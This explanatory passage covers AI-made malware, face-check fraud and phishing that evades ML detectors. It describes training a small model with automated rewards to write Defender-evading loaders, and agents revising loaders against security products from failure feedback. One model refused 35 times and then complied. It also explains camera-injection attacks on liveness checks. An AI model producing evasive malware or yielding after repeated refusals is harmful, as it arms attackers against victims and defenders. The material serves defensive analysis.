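Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* explains that Avery trained his own model because the big commercial ones often refuse to write malware, and using them means sending the work to another company. Existing small models that run on one's own hardware lacked the skill. Avery guessed that a small model could match a large one if it had to learn only one task. He started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a freely available model with 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many as DeepSeek R1, which he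 later compared it with.

His method was *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Developers often train chatbots on human judgements of which answer is better, but here a program marks the answers. In mathematics, for instance, it can compare the final answer with an answer key. The model tries each problem many times, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write out a full solution for the model to copy.

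Avery graded malware in a similar way. The model wrote a program, automatic checks tested whether it ran and whether Defender raised an alert, and training reinforced the more successful attempts. The task suits this method because a computer can check many programs at once without human help. Alerts also vary in severity, so the model could get credit for partial progress.

Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* quotes Avery as saying that the untrained model wrote working malware perhaps "one in a thousand times", and that none of it evaded detection. Rewarding these rare successes made working programs more common, and the model could then learn which of them set off fewer alerts.

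Before this stage, Avery had trained the model on about 53,000 examples, most of them solutions to programming contests. About 6,000 were loaders written by DeepSeek R1. Most of the loaders did not work, and Avery removed the few that evaded Defender so that the model could not memorise them. Outflank concludes that anyone could train a model to evade such products without knowing how to do it themselves. That seems a little too strong, because Avery's prompts named particular methods for the programs to use, and he had years of professional experience to help him choose them.

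The project cost $1,500 to $1,600, plus about three months of a specialist's time, which was the larger expense. The slides for the talk *Training Specialist Models* (Avery, 2025) list $250 and $1,100 for the final two training runs, so the rest presumably went on earlier trials. Avery stopped because of the cost while the model was still improving, so the method might achieve more than 8%.

### What 8% means

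Just over 8% of Dante's programs worked and raised no alert. The general models did far worse. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of them, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Sonnet's programs compiled nearly as often as Dante's, but many fewer of them worked.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, one success takes an average of 1/p attempts. For Dante, that is 1/0.08 = 12.5 attempts.

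| Model | Programs that worked without an alert | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Dante-7B | About 8% | 12 or 13 |
| Claude | Under 1% | More than 100 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.1% | About 91 |

The last row is doubtful. OODA Loop's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* draws on the same interview as Windows Central but puts DeepSeek's rate under 0.5%, which would mean more than 200 attempts per success. The lower figure fits better with Outflank's ranking of Claude above DeepSeek.

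An average hides a good deal of luck. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.08, this gives 49% after eight attempts, 66% after 13 and 95% after 36. Each program costs a fraction of a cent to generate, so 36 would cost less than a dollar. Testing takes longer, at several minutes per program, and requires computers and a copy of Defender for Endpoint.

Real attempts are not fully independent, but repeating a request does help to some extent. Outflank found that success improved substantially when the model wrote eight programs for each request. That would not have happened if the model could handle some requests easily and others not at all.

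The calculation also assumes that the attacker can test each program before using it. An untested program would have only an 8% chance of success, and a failure might alert the victim's security team. The ransomware-linked lab discovered by Sophos repeatedly tested malware on endpoint products to avoid such failures. But Defender for Endpoint reports to Microsoft's cloud, so failed trials could give Microsoft examples to learn from.

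The 8% is a share of everything the model wrote, including programs that did not compile or run. The other 92% therefore includes broken programs as well as ones Defender caught, although Windows Central's headline could lead a reader to think that Defender caught them all. If half of the programs worked, Defender would have missed 16% of the working ones, and an attacker who threw away the broken programs first would need only about six trials against the product.

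### Did Dante defeat a machine-learning model?

Avery's test can't show how Defender's machine-learning models scored the program, because it recorded only whether Defender raised an alert. If there was no alert, none of Defender's models, signatures, rules or behaviour monitoring classified the program as suspicious enough to report. A model may have given the program a low score or a fairly high score below the threshold, or no model may have examined this kind of program.

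Rules can make up a large part of such a product. Chester recovered nearly 20,000 rules and signatures from Cortex XDR, besides its seven models, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. Cortex is a different company's product, and these counts don't measure how much each part contributes, since one model can classify millions of files that no rule covers. But they are a reason not to assume that a missed detection was the model's mistake.

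To find out, somebody would have to rerun the same programs with different components switched off, or Microsoft would have to explain which components examined them. Microsoft does not appear to have published a reply to Avery's result.

The result is therefore weaker evidence about machine learning than the Cylance case, where the researchers watched the model's score change, but stronger evidence about a complete product, because the programs ran with behaviour monitoring active. The test covered only the first step of an intrusion, in which the payload started and contacted a server. If an attacker had then used it to copy saved passwords, as invoice.exe does in the earlier example, Defender would have had more suspicious behaviour to detect.

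### Cheap agents in 2026

Models have improved a great deal since Avery's talk, and a newer experiment suggests that they may no longer need special training. *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong et al., 2026) tested five inexpensive general models, including GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. Each worked as an *agent*, able to write files, run commands and act on the results.

The task was much like Dante's. The agent received a payload and had to write a loader that would run it on a Windows computer protected by one of six security products. It tested the loader first on an unprotected machine and then on the protected one, where it received a report on what had failed and could revise the loader for up to ten rounds. Each of the five models attacked all six products with three payloads, for a total of 90 runs.

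The agents succeeded in 71 of the 90 runs (79%). DeepSeek's model did best, with 17 successes in 18 runs, and Qwen3.7 Plus did worst, with 10. One to four weeks later, the researchers gave the products a day to update, then reran the successful programs.

| Product | Successful runs, out of 15 | Programs that still passed later |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Defender Antivirus | 15 | 14 |
| Trend Micro Deep Security | 14 | 14 |
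| Kaspersky | 13 | 8 |
| Elastic | 13 | 10 |
| Sophos | 11 | 11 |
| Bitdefender | 5 | 5 |

In total, 62 of the 71 programs (87%) still worked. Some of the nine failures may not have been detections, because four of the programs kept running but did not contact the server. The researchers told all six vendors about the results.

The 8% and 79% evasion rates, a year apart, aren't directly comparable because the two studies measured evasion differently. Avery counted single programs and treated any alert as a failure. Yuan and colleagues ignored alerts and counted a run as successful if the program survived for about 80 seconds and the payload could carry out a command and transfer files. They argue that a real attacker may not care about an alert if the commands still work. That is reasonable for a quick theft, but less so for an intrusion that takes days at a company where analysts read the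 alerts.

The products differ as well. Windows Defender Antivirus, which lost all 15 runs, is not the Defender for Endpoint that Avery tested. (Yuan and colleagues write that nobody had tested Dante's programs against an EDR product, but Avery's work did exactly that.)

The ten rounds explain only part of the gap. In 58 of the 90 runs (64%), the agent's program got through the first time it was tested against the security product. This is the closest comparison in the data to one attempt by Dante, although the agents could repair their programs on the unprotected machine beforehand.

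The agents also had help from a collection of published evasion methods with working code. Without it, successes fell from 17 to 13 out of 18 for DeepSeek's model and from 15 to 9 out of 18 for GLM-5.3 Flash. Even then, some agents may have found similar material on the web. The programs used the same basic approach in 50 of the 71 successes. The agents seem to have been good at adapting known methods rather than inventing new ones, and a vendor that learned to block this approach might stop many of the programs.

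Detailed feedback seems to have helped too, much as scores helped the people who copied Proofpoint's filter. With only pass-or-fail feedback, DeepSeek's model succeeded in 14 of 18 runs, no more than with its first submissions alone. It succeeded in 17 when the feedback identified which check had failed. GLM's successes rose only from 14 to 15, which could easily be chance.

Some results reflect the payloads and products more than the agents. The researchers first tested each payload in its standard, undisguised form, and the products stopped it in 15 of 18 cases. Trend Micro's product let through two of the three standard payloads, so weak detection of these payloads partly explains its 14 losses. Bitdefender let one standard payload through, but only one of five agents succeeded with that payload, while one refused and three failed. The failed agents' attempts to hide the payload may have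 made it look more suspicious.

Refusals were a minor obstacle, occurring in only four of the 90 runs. In one of these, GLM refused 35 times and then completed the task. The researchers deliberately chose lightweight models, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better if they did not refuse.

### AI-written malware on customers' computers

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malicious files with some connection to AI. Only 12 had turned up on customers' computers running the vendor's Cortex XDR, and the product raised an alert on every one. Most of the others were research demonstrations, security tests, or ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product as bait.

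The most widespread of the 12 was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations. It carried a valid digital signature, which at first kept the file scan from flagging it. Behaviour analysis then flagged it as suspicious, partly because its signer was rare in the customers' networks, and a cloud sandbox's verdict led to the block.

Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but does not help it evade detection. The 71 successful runs in *BypassGym* don't fit well with the claim about evasion. Unit 42 was also reporting on its own company's product, and its endpoint data end in June 2025, before Avery presented Dante and more than a year before Yuan and colleagues ran their tests.

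Unit 42's count could also miss malware written by a model like Dante. Unit 42 searched its customers' data for the hashes of known files, but such a model can write a different program for every victim, each with a new hash. The search would not find these programs even if they had run on customers' computers without raising an alert.

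## How do fraud rings get fake faces past remote identity checks?

Stolen passwords may not be enough to empty a bank account, because some banks also check the customer's face before they approve a transfer. Banks, lenders and crypto exchanges run a similar check when somebody opens an account online, as part of a process called *know your customer* (KYC). Fraudsters have been beating face checks since at least 2018. In the best-explained case, they replaced the camera feed with a prerecorded video, and the software had no way to detect the switch.

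### Four steps and two ways in

Suppose Anna applies for a loan on her phone. The lender's app photographs her identity card, checks that the card looks genuine, and then takes a selfie or a short video. A face-matching model compares the selfie with the photo on the card, and a liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. An *active* liveness check requires movements, such as a blink or a turn of the head. A *passive* one looks for traces of a fake without requiring any movement.

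The face match can't stop a fraudster who has a photo of Anna, because the photo shows her and the model is correct to report a match. Only the liveness check can stop the fraudster from using the photo to get the loan.

In a *presentation attack*, someone shows the camera a fake, such as a mask, a printed picture or a video on a screen (LexisNexis Risk Solutions, *The Dangerous Deepfake Duo*). Fortune (2019) describes tests in which the AI company Kneron got past a self-boarding gate at Schiphol Airport with a photo on a phone and fooled AliPay and WeChat payment tablets with masks.

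In an *injection attack*, the fraudster feeds fake video into the verification software in place of the camera's output. iProov (2023), a British company that sells face checks, points out that software can run injections automatically, whereas every presentation attack needs a person and a camera. At the time, testers had an international standard for presentation attacks but none for injection attacks.

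The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes a typical sequence in which the fraudster steals or forges an identity document, makes a matching face video, and injects it into the identity check. The fraudster also switches devices and network addresses so that the lender doesn't connect one application with the next.

### The Shanghai invoices

The clearest criminal case is from China, where companies issue official invoices through a government tax platform. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, a group bought high-definition photos and personal details on the black market and used an app to turn the photos into videos of faces that nodded, shook their heads, blinked and opened their mouths. One suspect said the group then used a special phone whose camera never started during the check.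 The platform received the prepared video instead and accepted it as live.

The group registered a shell company and issued fake invoices to clients. Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district said that two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, had been operating since 2018 and that the invoices totaled 500 million yuan ($76.2 million).

The 500 million yuan is the total face value of the invoices, not what the fraudsters earned. No client would pay full face value for a fake invoice, and sellers normally charge a fraction of it. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023) says that the two "collect[ed]" $77 million, which seems to be a misreading of the invoice total.

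Yuan (2021) reported in a Chinese newspaper after the prosecutors' press conference that the people who had beaten the face check were held criminally liable for misusing personal data. They had also run a service that helped others get past checks in government, security, payment and shopping apps. The prosecutors did not say how many checks were defeated. In a separate case in Guangzhou, a court imprisoned people for selling personal data that buyers could turn into fake face-check videos (BTW Media, *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users*).

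The equipment for beating a face check was cheap on the black market. *The Living Dead* (Wang, 2023) lists prices of $5 for a set of identity photos, $300 for software with video lessons, and $250 for a modified phone. It also mentions two young men who beat a local bank's face check in 2019 and created 76 fake accounts. At the listed prices, the equipment and 76 sets of photos would have cost $930, or about $12 an account.

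### What a liveness model can't see

A liveness model checks whether a video shows a live person. The product is designed to treat a pass as proof that this person is in front of the phone now, which follows only if the video has just come from the phone's camera. The check inspects the frames it receives but not how they arrived, as explained in *GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe* (2026), an advisory from BGD e-GOV CIRT, the Bangladeshi government's cyber-incident team.

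If a fraudster injects a genuine recording of someone blinking in place of the live camera feed, even a perfect liveness model should pass it, because the recording does show a live person. The check fails because the system wrongly trusts the channel that delivered the video.

Random prompts offer some protection, but a fraudster can get past them with a separate clip of each movement. Suppose the app asks for three different movements out of a possible five, in random order. There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible sequences, so a recording of one sequence would match the prompts once in 60 attempts on average. A fraudster with five clips, one for each movement, could match all 60 sequences by playing the clips in the order the app asks for. The Shanghai group had videos of at least four movements.

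A live face swap is more flexible. The fraudster performs the movements while software replaces his face with Anna's, so he can respond to unexpected prompts. But the software needs time to redraw each frame, and it can leave flicker, mismatched lighting or visible edges.

An injected recording of the real Anna only has to pass as video from the camera. An injected face swap also has to get past the models, which means the face match must accept it as Anna and any deepfake detector must miss its flaws.

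### Malware that collects faces

Criminals can trick real people into recording their own faces. In 2024, the Singaporean security company Group-IB described GoldPickaxe, malware that posed as Thai government apps on iPhones and Android phones. According to Group-IB's *Gold Rush is back to APAC*, the malware prompted victims to scan their faces and photograph their identity cards, and it could intercept their text messages. Its earliest traces date from October 2023, three months after Thailand's policy on face checks in banking took effect.

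The criminals first distributed the iPhone version through Apple's service for testing unfinished apps. After Apple removed it, they persuaded victims to install a management profile, a feature meant for company phones, which gave the criminals control of the device. The iPhone version did not exploit a flaw in Apple's software.

The evidence that criminals stole face data is much better than the evidence of how they used it. Group-IB's researchers had seen no documented case of anyone breaking into a bank account with the stolen data. They suspected that the criminals logged in from their own Android phones, and the Thai police confirmed this, saying that criminals were using captured face scans to pass the banks' checks. The police statement is important evidence that the method worked, but the police didn't say how many accounts were broken into or how much money was lost.

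Reports of the case often mention a Vietnamese victim who lost more than $40,000 after completing a face scan in a malicious app. The loss is real, but its link to GoldPickaxe is unconfirmed. Group-IB had no direct evidence that the malware was in Vietnam and inferred it from the face scan.

GoldPickaxe returned in July 2026 in a new Android version. BGD e-GOV CIRT reports 19 samples, one of which contained a list of 118 banking apps to target. The malware prompts victims to blink, smile, nod, turn their heads and open their mouths, much as a bank's liveness check would. It can also falsely report that the scan failed, so that the victim records another one. These recordings would give a criminal the separate clips needed to satisfy all 60 sequences in the earlier example.

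The advisory puts the average loss at $1,700 per successful case and annual losses in one region at $3 million or more, which would be about 1,800 cases a year. These figures cover everything the group behind GoldPickaxe does, including attacks that might not need a fake face because the malware lets criminals see or control the victim's own phone.

### 8,065 attempts at one lender

Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) gives the most detailed count from a single institution. Group-IB's fraud team helped a lender identify 8,065 attempts to pass its loan identity check with AI-generated photos. The team linked these attempts to 5,702 fraudulent accounts and 88 devices, 83 of them running Android.

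The white paper doesn't report how many of the attempts passed the check or how many led to a loan. An account can be fraudulent without ever receiving money, so even the figure of 5,702 is not a count of successes. Group-IB sells the product that detected the attempts.

Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* describes all 8,065 attempts as injection attacks. Group-IB's description of the case mentions only deepfake photos. Injection is likely, since Group-IB's paper discusses fake camera feeds on the same page, but the paper doesn't report how each photo reached the lender.

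The dates are also uncertain. The paper places the 8,065 attempts between January and August 2025, but later says that 1,618 of them came between September and December 2024. If the second statement is correct, the total covers a full year, and 6,447 of the attempts came in 2025. The 88 devices do seem to date from 2025, because the paper's monthly figures for new devices from January to August add up to 88.

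Group-IB credits its software with stopping the fraud from growing. The number of new devices fell from 64 in November 2024 to two in December, after the company added detection aimed at deepfakes. But attempts did not fall, and on the longer dating they rose from about 400 a month in late 2024 to about 800 a month in 2025. Some of that rise may come from better detection of attempts that the lender would previously have missed. The fraudsters may also have stopped adding devices and used the ones they had more often.

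An earlier case offers somewhat better evidence of success. Group-IB found more than 1,100 deepfake attempts at an Indonesian client, possibly the same lender, and said that fraudsters had got past the client's checks. The fraudsters took the photo from a stolen identity card, changed details such as the clothes and hairstyle, and submitted the result as a new picture of the same person. Again, the number of successful attempts is not reported.

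### An arrest in Spain

In August 2026, Spanish police arrested a man over 38 alleged attempts to impersonate 30 people in live video checks. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that he wanted digital certificates, which people in Spain use to prove their identity online and sign legally recognised documents. A certificate could therefore be worth more to a fraudster than a bank account.

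Police say the suspect used deepfake software for the face and a custom lighting rig to imitate the security features of a real identity card. The software briefly failed and showed his own face to the camera. Investigators found more than 320 phone lines, many registered in stolen names, on 24 devices. All of this is still an allegation, and SC Media does not report how many certificates he obtained.

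Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face* says a fraudster used deepfakes to open 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The article is an interview with a company founder, drafted by an AI system and checked by an editor. A court judgment or a statement from the bank would be much stronger evidence.

OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Bypass Facial Authentication and Commit Financial Fraud* (2026) summarises an Indian advisory which says that criminals capture people's faces through video calls and use them to get into financial services. The summary, which is AI-generated, doesn't give a number of victims. Successful bypasses are much harder to count than attempts, partly because a bank can't report a fake customer it never notices.

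### Tools for sale

Fraudsters can now use a ready-made tool instead of assembling the method themselves. OECD's *Deepfake Tool ProKYC Exploited for Crypto Exchange Fraud* (2024) collects news reports about ProKYC, a product that made fake identity documents and matching face videos for use against crypto exchanges. The OECD's monitor classifies the case as harm that has already happened, although its explanation refers to "potential financial losses".

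A newer product, JINKUSU CAM, changes a face during a live video session. Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* bases its description of the tool on information from VECERT, a company that tracks criminal sellers. According to the article, the tool is aimed at banks and crypto platforms and can sometimes alter the voice too. The article doesn't name any institution that the tool has fooled, so it is evidence that someone is selling a bypass but doesn't show that the bypass works.

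Group-IB's white paper lists ready-made false identities at $5 to $15, deepfake photos or videos at $10 to $50, and live face-swapping software at $1,000 to $10,000. Group-IB found 15 usernames advertising deepfake services in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 53 by September 2025. The growth shows that more sellers expect to find customers, but sellers have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do.

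A World Economic Forum study examined 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera-injection tools discussed or advertised online between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five of the 17 could swap faces in real time, and only three of those could send the result directly into a verification session. Most of the camera tools responded too slowly to random prompts, and the study concludes that most seem unable to defeat modern checks reliably.

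The study relied on the makers' own documents for its findings about face-swapping tools rather than testing them, and it did not test the camera tools against every commercial check. The tools it covered are also more than a year old now. Still, it suggests that a typical buyer in 2025 got a tool that could beat weak checks but not good ones.

### Tests on commercial products

Researchers have tested real face checks under better conditions than criminal cases provide. Wang examined 18 commercial kits that developers use to add face checks to Android apps. These kits are separate from systems built into the phone, such as Apple's Face ID. The Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote in a summary of its research on such apps that they were easier to bypass than people had thought.

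Remote identity checks are vulnerable partly because they split the work between phone and server. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023) studied a common design in which the phone takes the pictures and a trusted server checks them. The server may be well protected, but it receives only what the phone sends, and the phone may belong to the fraudster.

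Some products also run part of the check on the phone. Trend Micro's *AI vs AI* found providers that looked for a face in pictures of 128 by 128 pixels and judged which way it was facing at 224 by 224. Small pictures help customers with poor cameras, but they hide the flaws of a deepfake. Anyone who has the app can study the models inside it, and Sun and colleagues extracted liveness models from Android apps.

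iProov (2025) describes a test in which its attack team collected a person's details and pictures online, made a live face swap, and injected it into a financial company's app in place of the camera feed. The video passed the liveness check, and the team completed verification under a false identity. MITRE then published the case in its ATLAS catalogue.

The test is strong evidence about one check on one occasion. iProov doesn't name the app or say how many attempts the team needed, and SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) adds that the bypass happened in a test environment. A live service might have had further fraud controls after the face check. iProov calls the publication independent validation, but a report can be accepted into a catalogue without anyone repeating the experiment. iProov also competes in this market, and it used the result to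 argue that active liveness checks are especially vulnerable and that buyers should look for better-tested products.

### Percentages from companies that sell defences

Most numbers in news stories about fake faces are growth rates from identity-check companies. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) and iProov (2026) report their own, and Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) repeats a forecast from the company Shufti.

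| Company | Rise | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrust | 40% | Injection attacks, year on year | Entrust |
| Jumio | 88% | Injection attacks, 2025 | World Economic Forum |
| Shufti | 495% | Deepfake identity fraud, forecast for 2026 | Security Management |
| iProov | 783% | Injection attacks, 2024 | World Economic Forum |
| iProov | 1,151% | Injection attacks on Apple's iOS, second half of 2025 | iProov |

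These figures count attempts and don't measure how many worked. They also omit the starting number, so a rise of 1,151% could mean that 10 attacks became about 125, or that 10,000 became 125,100. A company's count can also rise because it gained customers or learned to recognise more attacks. The figures all point to growth in injection attacks, but a range from 40% to 1,151% gives little idea of how fast.

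Shufti's forecast is the most misleading of them because almost all of the predicted growth is in fake documents, not faces. Fake documents made up 11.9% of the deepfake fraud Shufti recorded in 2025, and it expects them to increase about 40 times, which accounts for some 94% of the predicted 495% rise in the total. It expects entirely synthetic faces to grow by 73%, so live video fakes and face swaps together would have to grow by only about 2% to produce that total.

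The World Economic Forum attributes the 783% figure to iProov and to 2024. Biometric Update's article on JINKUSU CAM attributes the same percentage to another company, CaraComp, as a finding from that week in 2026. The two companies could have arrived at the same number independently, but it seems more likely that the CaraComp figure is the older iProov statistic.

Identity Week repeats iProov's statement that a group it calls Grey Nickel has been "systematically bypassing" checks at banks and crypto exchanges on three continents. Outsiders can't confirm that the attacks succeeded, because the statement describes the victims only by industry and region.

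### Checking the camera as well as the face

Vendors have added checks on where the video came from, because better face models can't fully solve a problem that begins before the model receives the picture.

With *device attestation*, the phone sends the lender's server a signed statement that nobody has tampered with its operating system or the app. The server verifies the signature, which a fraudster can't easily forge. This should stop methods that depend on a modified phone, like the one in the Shanghai case. Half of the eight camera tools in the World Economic Forum's study needed a modified phone. So did an iPhone tool that Biometric Update described in September 2025, which required removing Apple's security restrictions.

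But the iProov team used an ordinary, unmodified Android phone. Attestation that looked only for tampering would probably have approved it.

*Virtual-camera detection* addresses that gap by looking for software that imitates a camera. On a phone, an app can search for known programs of this type and the traces they leave. Detection is harder on a computer, where a virtual camera can install itself as a driver and appear to every program as ordinary hardware. The World Economic Forum recommends that companies run checks in their own apps where they can, since a web page has fewer ways to examine the device. In its study, the simpler tools sometimes worked against browser checks but generally failed against apps with built-in integrity tests.

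Other defences make a live face swap harder to maintain. The app can flash colours on the screen and check whether the light on the face changes to match, or measure how quickly the person responds to a random prompt. Entrust, a vendor, says active checks with properly random prompts can bring successful fraud well below 0.1% in controlled deployments, which are favourable conditions. It also says liveness checks alone are not enough, because fraudsters turn to injection as the checks improve.

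Some of the most useful evidence comes from outside the image. In Group-IB's case, the lender received thousands of applications from 88 devices, and a real customer seldom applies for dozens of loans under different names from one phone. BGD e-GOV CIRT advises companies to look for the same face video in several accounts, and to flag any session in which the liveness check passes but the device check fails. Fraudsters respond by spreading their work over more devices, which may be why the Spanish suspect had 24.

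A fraudster can also go back to holding a fake in front of the camera of an unmodified phone. Attestation and virtual-camera detection would not detect this, so the decision would again depend on the liveness model. A product therefore needs both liveness detection and defences against injection. Buyers can now ask for evidence of both, because Europe has since introduced CEN 18099, a standard for testing resistance to injection. For certificates like those the Spanish suspect wanted, BGD e-GOV CIRT recommends supervised or in-person identity checks.

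## Do criminals attack the models themselves, and how would anyone know?

The Shanghai tax fraudsters got past a face check by replacing the camera feed, so they didn't have to fool the liveness model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues, argues that criminals in general get past models with simple tricks, and that the sophisticated attacks in research papers are rare or absent in real crime.

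Miao and colleagues computed gradients for Chrome's image classifier, which means they calculated how much each small change to an input would alter the model's score. This requires the model itself or a good copy of it. A phisher who blurs a bank's logo because blurred logos have worked before makes no such calculation, and may not know that a model will examine the page.

The paper grew out of a July 2022 research seminar where, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, people from industry kept telling academics that "real attackers guess". To check, the researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In 2020, the research firm Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or inputs designed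 to fool a model.

A keyword search is a crude test because a journalist writing about a phishing site that got past a filter has no reason to use either term. So the researchers also asked a security company for its data.

### 9,174 pages that confused a detector

The company sold a phishing detector made up of several image models. One tried to identify the logo on a page, another compared the page's appearance with that of known sites, and another looked for login forms. The product combined their results into a score and used it to block the page, allow it, or, if the score was uncertain, send it to human analysts.

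The detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. It gave uncertain results for 9,174 of those imitating the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages for signs that somebody had altered them to fool a model. They stopped after finding 100 candidates among about 4,600 pages, or roughly 2%. The rest had produced uncertain results because they looked unlike the detector's training examples, for instance when a company had a new logo.

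| Tactic | Pages, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one tactic. Many of the tactics interfere with software that reads text in pictures. If the software can't read the name in a blurred logo, the detector has less evidence of which company the page imitates. Phishers have used such methods for decades.

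The researchers traced none of the 100 pages to a gradient-based attack, but they did not rule one out. An educated guess and a calculated change can look the same, and they wrote that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. In their conference slides, they again ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". They have published the screenshots, so others can examine them.

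Algorithms probably produced under 3% of all pages like these, provided that the researchers could recognise an algorithm's work and that their sample of 100 was random. If the share had been 3%, a random sample of that size would have contained none only about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

In Miao and colleagues' study, students marked altered pages as abnormal about as often as unaltered ones, so two people looking at screenshots could miss a well-made attack. The sample also contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, which made the best attacks the least likely to appear in it. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "benign" score, and no analyst would have seen it.

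Attackers would also have struggled to compute this detector's gradients, because it ran on the company's servers. To learn its verdict, a phisher would have had to buy the company's product, open the fake page and wait to see whether the page appeared on a blocklist. An attack that needs 500 trials is easy on a private copy that takes a fraction of a second per trial, but it would take three weeks at an hour per trial. The results may therefore tell us little about what criminals do to detectors they can install.

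It is also unclear how many of the 100 pages reached a victim. Apruzzese and colleagues say that the phishers had "some degree of success". MITRE later added the case to its ATLAS catalogue, which says that the altered logos got past the model that detects brand impersonation, but that other components flagged the pages. By that account, the phishers evaded one model but did not bypass the product.

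Two of the paper's authors, Hyrum Anderson and Kevin Roundy, spoke on the subject again at the RSA security conference in 2023. *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, a summary from Robust Intelligence, where Anderson worked, says they described 11 tactics phishers were using and measured how often phishers created attacks automatically. The summary doesn't give the result of that measurement, which would be the most direct evidence on the question.

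### What a simple trick costs

A blurred logo may fool a detector but also make the victim suspicious. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues showed 126 people phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector. Some pages fooled most participants, while others were easy to spot.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) measured how often people miss ordinary and evasive phishing pages. Participants failed to recognise 49% of ordinary phishing pages, 37% of evasive pages found on the web, and 15% of pages that the researchers had altered by adding typing errors. To get the same number of victims as with ordinary pages, a phisher would need to reach about a third more people with the evasive pages found on the web (49/37 ≈ 1.32) and more than three times as many with the pages containing typing errors.

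These ratios are rough, because they compare two separate studies and because participants judging whether pages are genuine are more alert than someone checking a bank balance. But they suggest why an attacker might want something better than a blurred logo. People hardly notice changes like those made to fool Chrome's image classifier, so an attacker who used them would lose few victims.

The obstacle to attacking the models themselves is the work involved. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Contestants could see the detectors' scores, and four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The organisers ranked those four teams by how many times they had queried the detectors.

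The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, used 320 queries and submitted their last entry on day 42. The third-place entrant, who worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, apparently automating most of the work. The attack with the fewest queries may therefore have taken the most human time, up to 84 person-days against 12 for the solo entrant, although the winners spent part of that time waiting to see what their rivals did.

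The first and third teams relied on their knowledge of web pages, and the researchers take this as a sign that expertise matters more than algorithms. But the rules partly produced that result. The Kaspersky team had planned to copy the detectors' models but gave up because copying takes many queries. A criminal running an antivirus product on a private computer has no limit on queries.

In a 2022 online discussion that the paper quotes, Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at Sophos, said the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark, not calculating how to fool a model. He also asked why a vendor should prioritize this threat when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection.

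### Inside 1,300 phishing kits

A *phishing kit* is a ready-made package for running a fake site. It contains copies of a company's web pages, code that sends stolen passwords to the criminal, and often code for avoiding detection. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, August 2026) reports findings from 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023.

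| Evasion method | Kits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks listed network addresses | 600 | 46% |
| Checks what browser or crawler the visitor claims to use | 439 | 34% |
| Blocks certain internet providers | 312 | 24% |
| Copies the site to a random path | 140 | 11% |
| None | 284 | 22% |

The first three methods are forms of cloaking, meant to keep security companies from seeing the page. Of the kits, 412 blocked Google's addresses and 131 blocked those of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One kit turned away any visitor whose internet provider had "University" in its name. A phisher who keeps the vendor's crawler away doesn't need to know how the vendor's model works. The random path is meant to defeat blocklists that name a specific page.

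None of this hides the page from a detector that runs in the victim's browser, but Chrome's missed most phishing pages anyway.

The kits also show that most phishers put little effort into evasion. In 126 of them, the files for turning away unwanted visitors were identical. The methods changed little over the period, and 276 kits had the same code structure as another kit. If a gradient-based tool had been in common use, some seller would probably have packaged it for the same customers.

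The study didn't test for that directly. Ousat and colleagues focused on the code that runs on the phisher's server and don't report how many kits contained altered logos or disguised text. They noticed small differences between otherwise similar kits, which could fool a detector that compares pages by appearance, but they couldn't tell whether the differences were intentional. Their kits came from a public collection and a security company's feed, so the sample leaves out kits that nobody had caught. The newest kits date from March 2023, well before cheap AI agents could do this kind of programming.

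### A test lab linked to ransomware

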